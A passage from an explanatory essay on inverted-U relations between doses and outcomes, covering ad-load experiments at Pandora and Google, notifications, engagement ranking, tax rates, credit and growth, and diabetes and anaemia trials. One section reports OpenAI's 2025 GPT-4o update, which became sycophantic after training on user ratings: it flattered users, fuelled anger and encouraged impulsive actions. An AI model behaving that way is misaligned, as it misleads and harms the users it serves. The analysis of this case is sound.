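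Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for every slot, and the experiment covered only its mobile app, so the actual number of advertisements ranged from 2.7 an hour in the lightest group to 5.0 in the heaviest. That is 84% more. The paper's abstract gives the difference as more than double, which is true only of the number of slots.

| Advertisements per hour | Listening in the final month (control group = 100) |
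|---|---|
| 2.7 | 101.8 |
| 3.1 | 101.1 |
| 3.6 (control) | 100.0 |
| 4.3 (four breaks) | 98.2 |
| 5.0 | 97.1 |

Each extra advertisement per hour reduced listening by 2.08%, plus or minus about 0.23 percentage points. Goli and colleagues added a squared term to allow for a curve, but it was small and not significant. The experiment could have detected a hump within the range tested, but it found a straight decline. A turning point could still exist below 2.7 advertisements an hour, the fewest any group heard, but the data give no evidence of one.

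The experiment needed to be long as well as large. The difference in listening between the groups grew slowly and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end, so an experiment lasting a month or two would have measured about a third of the effect. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later experiment on more than seven million Pandora users, in which listening also took more than a year to stabilize, while subscriptions took less than six months.

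When Pandora users heard more ads, about 82% of the resulting decline in listening came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether. The other 18% came from less listening on the days they used it, so session length would have been a poor early warning of the decline.

The same figures show why a company that counts advertisements might not notice a problem. Within the tested range, the number of advertisements heard kept rising as the load increased, even though listening fell. Multiplying advertisements per hour by hours of listening suggests that the group with the highest load heard about 34% more advertisements than the control group in the final month, despite listening 2.9% less. If listening kept falling in a straight line as the load increased, the total would peak at about 26 advertisements an hour, but that is five times the highest load in the experiment, too far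 outside the data for the estimate to be reliable.

Heavier advertising also led more people to buy the advertisement-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. Subscriptions rose because Pandora had made the free version worse, though such a rise usually looks like a sign of a better product.

The experiment shows how a nuisance affects later listening time, which is still a form of engagement. It did not measure how much listeners enjoyed the service. If some listeners would be better off with less radio, as in the model of the divided user, listening less would not be a loss to them.

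### What Pandora's ordinary data would have shown

Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect of advertising from the control group alone, as a company without an experiment would have to. Advertising varied a good deal within that group because advertisers wanted to reach some listeners more than others.

| Method | Change in listening per extra advertisement per hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised groups | −2.1% |
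| Control group, simple comparison | −3.5% |
| Control group, adjusted for earlier use, age and zip code | −6.3% |
| Control group, using advertisers' demand by age and region | −11.5% |

The more sophisticated methods adjusted for differences between people, which normally makes an estimate more accurate but here made it less accurate. Part of the reason is that Pandora limits how often each listener hears the same advertisement, so people who listen for many hours run out of advertisements and then hear fewer per hour. Advertising therefore looks more damaging in the data than it is.

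Comparing the same people before and after didn't solve this problem either. That method estimated a decline of 6.6%, while the experiment found a decline of 2.3% for comparable listeners. For subscriptions, the non-experimental data even pointed in the wrong direction, suggesting that more advertising would reduce them. Claims about heavy use of a platform often rest on data like these, with no experiment to check them against.

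### How users learn to ignore advertisements

Google's search-advertising team wanted to measure how people who keep seeing bad advertisements gradually learn to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain that a long experiment is not enough, because the immediate effect of a change also varies over time and can hide the learning.

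Google therefore shows the same new advertisements to two groups. One group sees them every day. Google redraws the other group each day from people who normally see the old advertisements. Both groups see the same advertisements on a given day, so a difference in how often they click must come from what they saw before. After the experiment ends, Google can also show everyone identical advertisements and check whether people who previously saw different ones still behave differently.

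The studies typically lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the amount and ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. On smartphones, the long-term effects were strong enough that Google cut its advertising load by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both the user experience and the business benefited, but they give no figures for either.

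Fewer advertisements could bring in more clicks. Suppose a page carries *n* advertisements, and people used to that number click on each one with a probability of (10 − *n*)%.

| Situation | Advertisements per page | Chance of a click on each | Clicks per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 8 | 2% | 16 |
| Just after the cut | 4 | 2% | 8 |
| After people have adjusted | 4 | 6% | 24 |

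A short experiment would find that cutting the advertisements per page from eight to four halves the clicks, so the company would keep all eight. In the long run, the same cut raises clicks by 50%. Short-run clicks rise in a straight line with the number of advertisements. The peak, at five per page, appears only over a period long enough for people to change their habits.

If Google's revenue rose because of the cut, its old ad load must have been past the long-run turning point. We can't confirm that from the public account, because smartphones and their users changed a great deal over the same two years. The remaining ads may also have been better. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, so removing the worst ads might have a different effect from removing ads at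 random.

### When advertisements help, or seem to make no difference

Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages*, analysed an experiment on 3.3 million American users of another search engine. Some saw the usual search advertisements and the others saw less prominent ones. People were keener to use the service when it showed more advertising, which suggests that users on the whole preferred that version. Newer websites were more likely to advertise, so the advertisements may have helped people find sites that the ordinary results did not yet rank highly.

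The Pandora line and the difference that Sahni and Zhang found come from different products. An audio advertisement interrupts a song, while a search advertisement may be what the person was looking for. The change of sign between the products is therefore not evidence that either one has an inverted U, with advertising useful at low levels and annoying at high levels.

*Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) summarises a comparison between randomly chosen Facebook users who had gone nine years without advertisements in their feeds and others who had seen them. A deactivation experiment used real payments to find out how much money the 53,083 participants would need to give up Facebook for a time. This measures what access is worth to people, so it is closer to the target than clicks or hours. The two groups valued Facebook about equally.

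The registration offers two explanations: either advertisements bother people very little, or benefits such as discovering products make up for the annoyance. A third possibility is a hump, with people valuing Facebook most when it has a few advertisements. The experiment compared only no advertisements with the usual number, so the value might also be flat throughout. The comparison of 100-word and 500-word answers left the same alternatives open. Here, a third group with half the usual number of advertisements would help to separate them.

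### Sending fewer notifications

Notifications are an obvious way for a platform to raise engagement, since each one prompts the user to come back. In an account quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook data scientists describe an experiment in which some users received only a few notifications. At first, these users visited less. The team suspected that greater satisfaction would eventually bring more use, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Visits slowly recovered and ended up higher than under the usual volume of notifications. The data scientists report that satisfaction also rose.

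The difference between the two groups changed sign over time, although the groups stayed the same. A team that stopped after a few weeks would have concluded, correctly for those weeks, that notifications increase use. The quoted account gives no figures for the loss or the gain, so the final gain may be tiny.

The experiment also made the average notification more relevant as it reduced the number, because Facebook kept the ones it expected people to rate most highly. Sending the same small number chosen at random might have lowered use permanently. Even these users still received a few notifications, so the experiment doesn't show whether sending none would be better or worse.

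Meta (2022) describes a related change at Instagram. An older system selected notifications by predicting which ones people would click. A newer one predicted how much a notification would change what the person did. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, and engagement did not decline. Clicks are a poor guide because someone who opens the app every hour will click on many notifications but would have opened it anyway. More notifications meant more clicks, but many of them added no engagement, so engagement levelled off rather than fell.

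### Ranking by engagement and by stated preference

Hours and visits can't measure whether people want to see what they spend time on. In a preregistered study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users directly. They compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with those the same users would have seen in reverse chronological order.

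The engagement ranking selected more tweets that were emotionally charged and more that were hostile to a political out-group. Users reported that these tweets made them feel worse about that group. They also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose. This supports the divided-user model's central assumption that what people engage with can differ from what they want. But the preference finding applies only to political tweets, and it does not show that users disliked them.

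The study also considers a third ranking, by what users say they want. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have favoured tweets that users already agreed with. Chronological order ignores engagement, and ranking by stated preference serves a different goal, so neither tests an intermediate weight on engagement. To look for an inverted U, Milli and colleagues would need several rankings that give engagement gradually increasing weight. A little weight might well improve on chronological order by filtering out dull tweets, even if full weight does not.

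The study also measured reactions to particular tweets, not how people felt after months with either ranking. The Pandora and Facebook experiments show that reactions to a change in a service can take a year to settle.

### User feedback and the GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of each answer, which seem closer to the target than clicks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

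OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In A/B tests before release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update.

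In this case, a proxy looked good in a short two-group test but led to a worse product. The case is weaker evidence of an inverted U, because OpenAI changed several things in the same update and did not publish results for models trained with different weights on user feedback. A small weight might have improved the model, since a thumbs-down often indicates a bad answer, or any weight might have made it more sycophantic. Training a series of models that differ only in that weight, and measuring their sycophancy and helpfulness separately, could distinguish these possibilities.

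### Four weeks with a chatbot

In a larger trial on wellbeing, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

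In the randomised comparison of conversation types, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. All nine groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

The result that seems most like an inverted U is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, whichever group they were in. But the researchers set only a minimum time, and participants chose how much longer to spend, so lonely people may have used the chatbot more because they were lonely. The Pandora data show that such a comparison can be far from the experimental result, even after adjustment for earlier behaviour.

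The same caution applies to the finding that voice chatbots initially seemed to do better than text on loneliness and dependence, but that the advantage shrank among heavy users. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, but not to heavy use. If voice and text attract different kinds of heavy users, comparing heavy users across the groups no longer compares similar people. A trial could test for a turning point directly by randomly limiting people to, say, 5, 20 or 60 minutes a day.

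### What companies have not published

Companies could answer many of these questions with data they already have. According to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day and keep a group of users out of all of them to measure the combined effect over a long period. This combined effect can differ from the sum of the effects in short tests, as OpenAI discovered when changes that each looked good had bad results when combined. However, keeping one group out of every test only allows a comparison between all of the changes and none.

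Even the published experiments leave out a lot. Pandora let researchers report listening only relative to the control group, and they agreed not to discuss what the results mean for company policy. Outsiders can therefore work out the percentage change in listening but not the number of hours, and can't calculate which advertising load would earn Pandora the most.

Selective publication may also distort the evidence. A company has much more reason to announce that fewer notifications pleased users and increased visits than to announce that a feature increased visits for years while users grew less satisfied. The first result reflects well on the company and shows no conflict between its interests and its users'. The public record would then contain mostly cases in which engagement and satisfaction eventually move together, however common the other cases are. Companies may also have tried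 and abandoned much higher doses than the published ones, in which case the results that would show a decline most clearly are unpublished.

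## Economic quantities and treatment targets

Governments and doctors also adjust quantities to try to improve outcomes, and much more of their evidence is public. Some of it comes from observational comparisons of countries, and some from trials that counted deaths.

### Where tax revenue peaks

A tax rate works like a dose because a government sets it. Suppose the tax base, the income that people earn and report, is proportional to (1 − t)^e, where t is the tax rate. The elasticity e measures how strongly people respond. If the share of income they keep falls by 1%, the base shrinks by about e%. Revenue is then proportional to

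t(1 − t)^e.

The slope of this curve has the same sign as 1 − t − et, so revenue peaks at t = 1/(1 + e). The last three columns show revenue as a percentage of the maximum for that elasticity.

| e | Rate with the most revenue | Revenue at 50% | Revenue at 67% | Revenue at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 89% | 67 | 86 | 97 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 79 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.40 | 71% | 88 | 99 | 97 |
| 0.50 | 67% | 92 | 100 | 93 |

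Few people dispute that this curve has a peak, since a rate of zero raises nothing and a rate of 100% leaves little reason to report any income. The location of the peak is less certain. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2012), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, put the best available estimates of the elasticity for the United States between 0.12 and 0.40. In this formula, that range alone moves the peak from 89% to 71%.

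The range is hard to narrow because the differences are small. If a government raises the rate from 40% to 50%, the base shrinks by 4.5% when e is 0.25 and by 8.7% when e is 0.5. A mild recession in the same year could hide the difference. The formula assumes that e is the same at every rate. If people look harder for loopholes as the rate climbs, revenue peaks at a lower rate than the one calculated from an elasticity measured at moderate rates.

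Misjudging the revenue-maximising rate costs the treasury fairly little. A government that sets the rate at 80% because it believes e is 0.25, when e is really 0.5, collects 7% less than it could. But the tax base is then 23% smaller than at the revenue-maximising rate, so taxpayers lose much more than the treasury.

### Credit and economic growth

Economists often measure financial development by credit to the private sector, meaning loans to firms and households, as a percentage of GDP. Banks and other lenders can help an economy grow by directing savings to good investments. For a long time, studies found that countries with more credit grew faster.

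Arcand, Berkes and Panizza (2012), in *Too Much Finance?*, added the square of credit to the usual regression of growth on credit, so that growth could rise with credit and then fall. They used data from 1960 to 2010 and controlled for initial income, education, government spending, trade openness and inflation. Some of their regressions compare countries over several decades, while others follow countries through five-year periods and use earlier values of the variables to help separate cause from effect.

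| Data and method | Credit at which growth peaks (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Countries compared over 1970–2000 | 83 |
| Countries compared over 1970–2010, flexible curve | 76 |
| Five-year periods up to 1995 or 2000 | 140 |
| Five-year periods up to 2005 | 100 |
| Five-year periods up to 2010 | 90 |
| The same, without countries that ever exceeded 165% | 69 |

The journal version of *Too much finance?* (2015) gives the threshold as 100%, which summarizes a wide range of estimates. Even in the first row of the table, a 90% interval for the turning point runs from 65% to 124%.

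The hump would explain why the benefit of credit seemed to vanish in newer data. In the five-year data up to 1995, credit was above 90% of GDP in only 5% of observations, so a straight line mostly measured the rising side. By 2010 the share was 11%. A straight line fitted across a peak gets flatter as more points fall beyond the peak, even if the underlying curve stays the same. Arcand and colleagues also found that a quadratic fitted to data up to 2005 predicted growth in 2005–2010 better than a straight line did (average squared error of 5.6 against 6.4). However, this is a single test, and the conditions favoured the quadratic because the forecast period includes the financial crisis, which hit several high-credit countries.

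### Why a negative squared term is not enough

A significant negative squared term shows that the fitted curve bends downward, but the curve may still rise throughout the data, with its peak beyond the highest observed value. *With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2010) therefore tests for an inverted U by checking whether the slope is significantly positive at the lowest observed value and significantly negative at the highest. The test's p-value is the larger of the p-values for the two slopes.

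Arcand, Berkes and Panizza (2026), in *Too Much Finance Redux*, apply it to data up to 2019. For 104 countries between 2000 and 2019, the part of annual growth that depends on credit, x, is

0.0342x − 0.000142x².

Credit ranged from about 3% to 187% of GDP just before the period began. An extra 10 percentage points of credit was associated with annual growth 0.33 percentage points higher at the bottom of that range and 0.19 points lower at the top. The test rejects a curve that never turns (p = 0.012). In ten-year periods ending by 2000, the squared term was also negative but not significant, and the fitted peak was at 210% of GDP. With a p-value of 0.38, those data give no good evidence that growth eventually falls as credit rises.

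The Lind–Mehlum test still assumes that a quadratic is the right shape. Suppose that credit adds 2 points to growth, linearly, as it rises from zero to 80% of GDP, and that further credit up to 200% has no effect. If countries are spread evenly over this range, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at 2.1 points when credit is 141% of GDP and falls to 1.8 points at 200%. Its slope is positive at one end and negative at the other, so with enough countries the test would confirm a decline that doesn't exist.

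The same thing seems to happen with real data in *Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025), a critique of a published survey. The predictor was a seven-point scale, with 38% of answers between 1 and 2 and less than 10% between 6 and 7. The quadratic fell at the high end, but the fall disappeared when Simonsohn removed only the answers below 2. The steep rise among low values had bent the whole curve, including the part with few observations.

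### Two lines instead of a curve

Simonsohn's 2018 alternative fits one straight line to the data at low values of the predictor and another to the data at high values. The relationship counts as an inverted U only if the first line rises and the second falls, both significantly. In the plateau example, a second line that began anywhere past 80% would be flat, so the test would correctly find no decline.

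Deciding where to split the data is difficult. The procedure first fits a flexible curve and finds the nearly flat region around its highest point. It makes a trial split in the middle of that region, then moves the split to give more observations to the line with weaker evidence. Simonsohn calls this the "Robin Hood" procedure. It improves the chance of detecting a real hump without assuming the two sides have the same shape. In the survey, the two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

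One criticism is that each line gives only an average slope. Suppose an outcome rises from 0 to 8 as the dose goes from 0 to 4, falls to 2 at a dose of 7, and climbs back to 5 at a dose of 10. If doses are spread evenly and the split is at 4, the second line falls by 0.5 per unit. Given enough data, the test would report an inverted U, even though anyone with a dose above 7 would benefit from more. The test can also miss a real fall if few observations lie beyond the peak, as is common with credit. Plotting the flexible curve as well helps with both problems, though its far end may be very uncertain.

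Both tests describe only the observed relation, so even a clear hump could come from other differences between countries.

### Doctors, telephones and growth

The economist William Cline made that objection in a policy brief in 2015. Poor countries tend to grow faster than rich ones as they catch up, and rich countries tend to have more credit. If a regression doesn't fully capture the slowdown at higher incomes, the squared credit term can pick up some of it. As a check, Cline replaced credit with the number of doctors, research technicians or telephone lines. Each produced an inverted U, even though it is implausible that having too many doctors slows an economy down.

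His brief also gave an algebraic argument. Let growth be G = α − βY, where Y is income and β is positive, and let credit be F = γ + δY, so that it has no effect of its own. Suppose a regression on Y, F and F² attributes only a share σ of the true slowdown to income. The two credit terms must then account for the rest:

δ(π + 2θF) = −(1 − σ)β,

where π is the coefficient of credit and θ that of its square. If π is positive, θ has to be negative.

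*Too Much Finance or Statistical Illusion* (Arcand, Berkes and Panizza, 2015) replies that the proof assumes what it sets out to prove, because nothing in the algebra makes π positive. This objection is sound. If credit depended exactly on income, a regression couldn't separate their effects, and if it depended on income with some random variation, a regression would correctly estimate credit's effect as zero on average.

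Cline's underlying worry still applies if growth falls faster and faster as income rises but the regression allows only a straight-line effect of income. Credit squared will then capture part of the missing curvature. If income and the random variation in credit are both symmetrically distributed, this creates a false hump that peaks at the average level of credit. The estimated turning points are well above that average, which is 41% of GDP in the 2026 data, so the simplest case doesn't fit. But credit is far from symmetrically distributed, which could shift a false peak.

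In their reply, Arcand and colleagues ran a more direct check by adding the square of (log) income to the regression. In the full sample, the squared credit term stayed strongly significant, with a peak at about 82% of GDP. When they left out the United States, Ireland, Spain and Iceland, the term's size barely changed, but it was no longer significant. They describe the result as robust. A firmly established decline shouldn't lose significance when four of 133 countries are dropped, although these four had large financial sectors and so supplied much of the information about credit levels beyond the peak.

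They also repeated Cline's regressions with country and year fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries and shocks common to all. The humps for doctors and research disappeared, but the one for telephones remained. They tentatively suggest this is because some countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones. The credit hump also remains with fixed effects, but this is weak evidence that it is causal, because at least one hump that almost certainly isn't causal remains too.

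According to *Non-linearities in the Relationship between Finance and Growth* (Panizza, 2017), Cline prefers the model without fixed effects, but Panizza disagrees. Cline's follow-up, *Further Statistical Debate on "Too Much Finance"*, criticises separate OECD work that fitted mainly straight lines and found that more credit lowers growth. He points out that those lines, taken literally, imply that the best amount of finance is none. He reports that the negative effect reverses when he adjusts incomes for differences in purchasing power and drops the country fixed effects.

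The size of the estimated harm is another reason for caution. Cline calculated from the original estimates that Japan could have grown 1.6 percentage points faster each year by cutting credit from 178% to 90% of GDP. Arcand and colleagues reply that Japan had a banking crisis at the time, and that the figure falls to 0.95 points when their model allows for crises. That is still a very large gain to expect from less lending.

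### Newer estimates

For the 2026 update, Arcand and colleagues ran the regressions for every possible starting year, so that nobody could accuse them of picking a convenient one. They also dropped the complicated method behind their earlier five-year estimates, which other economists had criticised for relying on weak instruments. The turning point mostly falls between 70% and 120% of GDP. For growth over 30 years, they give a range of about 50% to 80% in the text, but their table puts the latest estimate at 95%.

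The hump is clearer in some periods than in others. In the regressions that follow countries over time, it becomes significant only once the data include growth after 2000. With a moving 30-year window and ten-year growth periods, the Lind–Mehlum test is no longer significant in windows ending after 2015. The paper attributes this to a lack of data, which is plausible but hard to check. The regressions also share most of their observations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among separate studies.

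Their tables can also be used to compare the quadratic with the logarithm of credit, which keeps rising, but more and more slowly. For growth in 1970–1989, a regression with the logarithm explains 24.3% of the variation between countries, and the quadratic, which has one more coefficient to adjust, explains 24.6%. In 2000–2019 the figures are 34.7% and 36.7%. There is thus no reason to prefer a hump to a curve that only flattens in the early data, and a modest reason in the recent data.

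Cho, Desbordes and Eberhardt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of ‘Excessive’ Financial Development*, dispute the fall more directly. They estimate how crossing a high level of credit affected income per person in each country, using trends in countries that stayed below that level for comparison. In the 38 countries where credit exceeded 92% of GDP, staying above that level for a typical 13 or 14 years had a small negative effect that was not statistically significant. Very long stays above 119% were associated with incomes about 15% higher when the comparison countries were reasonably similar, but only five of the 24 countries that exceeded 119% had spent more than 15 years above it.

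They also plotted income against credit for each of the 38 countries. Only 13 plots showed the expected hump, although the usual pooled regressions on the same data did show one. A curve fitted to all countries together can therefore bend downward even if most countries don't follow that pattern.

But this doesn't fully contradict the earlier work. If growth follows a symmetrical hump that peaks when credit is 94% of GDP, a country at 128% grows as fast as it would at 60%, and faster than it would at 40%. A country above the threshold can therefore do as well as it would below it, or better, even though a further increase in credit would slow its growth. Cho and colleagues look for such damage by testing whether results get worse with more years above the threshold, but the number of years doesn't show how far above it credit rose. A crash can also push credit back below the threshold, so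 that the weak growth afterwards isn't counted against high credit. Cho and colleagues checked for this by studying banking crises and found no sign that high credit made countries more vulnerable to the usual triggers.

*Financial Development, Growth, and Crisis* (Loayza, Ouazad and Rancière, 2018), a review of the wider field, calls the literature on too much finance "emerging and controversial". That still seems fair. There is good evidence that extra credit helps growth less when credit is already high, but much weaker evidence that it causes growth to fall.

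The use of credit may matter more than the total amount. Panizza cites a study of 45 countries in which households' share of credit ranged from 20% to 85%. Growth was associated with credit to firms but not with credit to households. If financial sectors grow mainly through mortgage lending, the curve could bend because the extra credit goes to households rather than firms. A limit on total credit would then also block useful loans to firms. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, since Cho and colleagues found no harm from high household credit either.

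### Blood sugar and survival

In clinical trials, researchers can randomly assign patients different target levels of a marker, but no one can do this with national credit. In type 2 diabetes the usual marker is HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over two or three months. Stratton and colleagues (2000) analysed patients in a large British study and found that each percentage point lower HbA1c was associated with 21% fewer diabetes-related deaths, and they saw no level below which the benefit stopped.

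*Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008) reports the results of the ACCORD trial, which tested whether lowering HbA1c towards normal would prevent heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. The patients had diabetes and a high risk of heart disease, and their median HbA1c at the start was 8.1%.

| | Intensive treatment | Standard treatment | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
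|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,128 | 5,123 | |
| Target HbA1c | below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% | |
| Median HbA1c after a year | 6.4% | 7.5% | |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 | 0.90 (0.78–1.04) |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 186 | 235 | 0.76 (0.62–0.92) |
| Death from any cause | 257 | 203 | 1.22 (1.01–1.46) |

A hazard ratio of 1.22 means that, at any given time, patients in the intensive group were dying at a rate 22% higher than the comparison group. There was about one extra death for every 95 patients over an average of three and a half years, and the investigators ended the intensive treatment early. The marker had moved as planned and non-fatal heart attacks had become less common, so someone who watched only those two measures would have judged the treatment a success.

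The lower end of the confidence interval for deaths is close to 1, so the true increase may have been small. With only two groups, the trial can't show whether some HbA1c between 6.4% and 7.5% would have been better than both. Combining it with earlier trials that compared higher levels could produce an inverted U, but those trials often enrolled younger or more recently diagnosed patients.

### Haemoglobin in kidney disease

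Failing kidneys make too little of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so many patients become anaemic. Low haemoglobin is associated with poor survival in these patients, and the drug epoetin alfa raises haemoglobin levels. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh et al., 2006) reports the results of the CHOIR trial, which randomly assigned patients with chronic kidney disease who weren't on dialysis to one of two haemoglobin targets.

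| | Higher target | Lower target | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 715 | 717 | |
| Target haemoglobin (g/dL) | 13.5 | 11.3 | |
| Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure | 125 | 97 | 1.34 (1.03–1.74) |
| Death | 52 | 36 | 1.48 (0.97–2.27) |

The trial stopped early, after a median follow-up of 16 months. Patients with the higher target did clearly worse on the combined measure, but the difference in deaths alone could have been due to chance. The higher-target group happened to include somewhat more people who had already had heart bypass surgery. Quality of life, the main benefit expected from higher haemoglobin, improved by about the same amount in both groups.

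In *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes and Chronic Kidney Disease*, Pfeffer and colleagues (2009) reported a larger trial of 4,038 patients. About half received a similar drug with a haemoglobin target of 13. The others received a placebo and were given the drug only if their haemoglobin fell below 9. Deaths were about equal (hazard ratio 1.05, 0.92 to 1.21), but 101 people on the drug had strokes, compared with 53 on placebo. This is good evidence against aiming for 13, but it doesn't show that survival rises before it falls.

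### Harm from the level or from the means

Both trials intensified treatment to change a marker. The extra harm could come from the new level of the marker or from the drugs and procedures needed to reach it. If the level is harmful, doctors should aim for a less extreme one whatever drug they use. If the drugs or procedures are harmful, the same level might be safe for patients who can reach it with less treatment or a different treatment.

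Riddle and colleagues (2010) analyzed deaths in ACCORD by patients' average HbA1c during treatment. In the intensive group, the risk of death rose steadily as average HbA1c went from 6% to 9%. Intensive treatment appeared more dangerous than standard treatment only among patients whose average stayed above 7%. The excess deaths therefore seemed to be among patients whose blood sugar had not come down despite repeated attempts to lower it. If 6.4% were simply too low, one would expect the excess among patients whose blood sugar had come down.

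It doesn't settle the question, though, because patients weren't randomly assigned to respond well or poorly. Suppose that each group has 800 patients who respond well to treatment and 200 who respond poorly, and that poor responders are sicker to begin with. The table shows deaths under two invented explanations, both of which give totals of 40 with standard treatment and 50 with intensive treatment.

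| Patients | Deaths if the extra drugs harm poor responders | Deaths if low blood sugar harms good responders |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 800 good responders | 24 | 24 |
| Standard: 200 poor responders | 16 | 16 |
| Intensive: 800 good responders | 24 | 34 |
| Intensive: 200 poor responders | 26 | 16 |

In the intensive group, only the poor responders stay above 7%. Their death rate is 13% under the first explanation and 8% under the second, compared with 3% and 4.25% for good responders. In the standard group, nearly everyone stays above 7% by design, and 4% of them die. Intensive treatment therefore looks worse above 7% under both explanations, while the good responders' death rate is hard to distinguish from 4% without data on many more deaths. The pattern that Riddle and colleagues found can arise even if low blood sugar is the cause.

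A fair test would compare the poor responders in each group, but doctors never treated the standard group intensively enough to identify its poor responders.

Recorded severe episodes of dangerously low blood sugar, or hypoglycaemia, don't account for most of the excess deaths in the intensive group, even though that group had many more of them. Bonds and colleagues (2010) found that, in both groups, patients who had needed help with such an episode died more often than those who hadn't. Among patients with an episode, the annual death rates were 2.8% with intensive treatment and 3.7% with standard treatment. Among those without one, the rates were 1.2% and 1.0%, a gap of about the same relative size as in the whole trial. Milder or unnoticed episodes might still account for most of the excess.

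The ADVANCE trial, published in the same year as ACCORD, gives stronger reason to doubt that the HbA1c level alone caused the extra deaths in ACCORD. ADVANCE lowered average HbA1c to 6.5% in its intensive group of more than 5,500 patients, against 7.3% with standard care. There were 498 deaths in the intensive group and 533 in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06). ADVANCE reached nearly the same level as ACCORD more gradually, with a different mix of drugs and far fewer cases of severe hypoglycaemia. Its patients also started with lower HbA1c, so the difference in treatment isn't the only possible explanation for the different results.

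In a trial of the newer diabetes drug empagliflozin, Zinman and colleagues (2015) found 32% lower mortality than with placebo, although the drug reduced HbA1c by only about half a percentage point at first and less later on. Such a small reduction is unlikely to explain so large a benefit, which probably comes mostly from the drug's other effects. With other treatments, HbA1c can fall a lot while survival gets worse.

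The evidence on haemoglobin is similar. Szczech and colleagues (2008) re-analysed CHOIR and found that patients who needed high doses of epoetin or missed their target did worse. Among patients who reached their target, those assigned to the higher one had no detectable extra risk. As in ACCORD, poor responders may have been sicker already, since inflammation both weakens the response to epoetin and shortens life. Goodkin and colleagues (2011) found that dialysis patients whose haemoglobin was above 12 without epoetin or a similar drug didn't die more often than other patients. These patients were unusual and not randomly selected, but their high haemoglobin didn't appear to be dangerous in itself.

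A trial could separate the two explanations by randomising only patients whose blood sugar has stayed high after several increases in treatment. Half would receive still more treatment, and the other half would keep their current drugs and accept the higher HbA1c. More deaths among those who received more treatment, without much change in their blood sugar, would suggest that the treatment itself causes the harm. Another trial could test whether a low HbA1c is itself harmful by using different doses of a drug that rarely causes hypoglycaemia to bring similar patients to an HbA1c of 6.4% or 7.5%.
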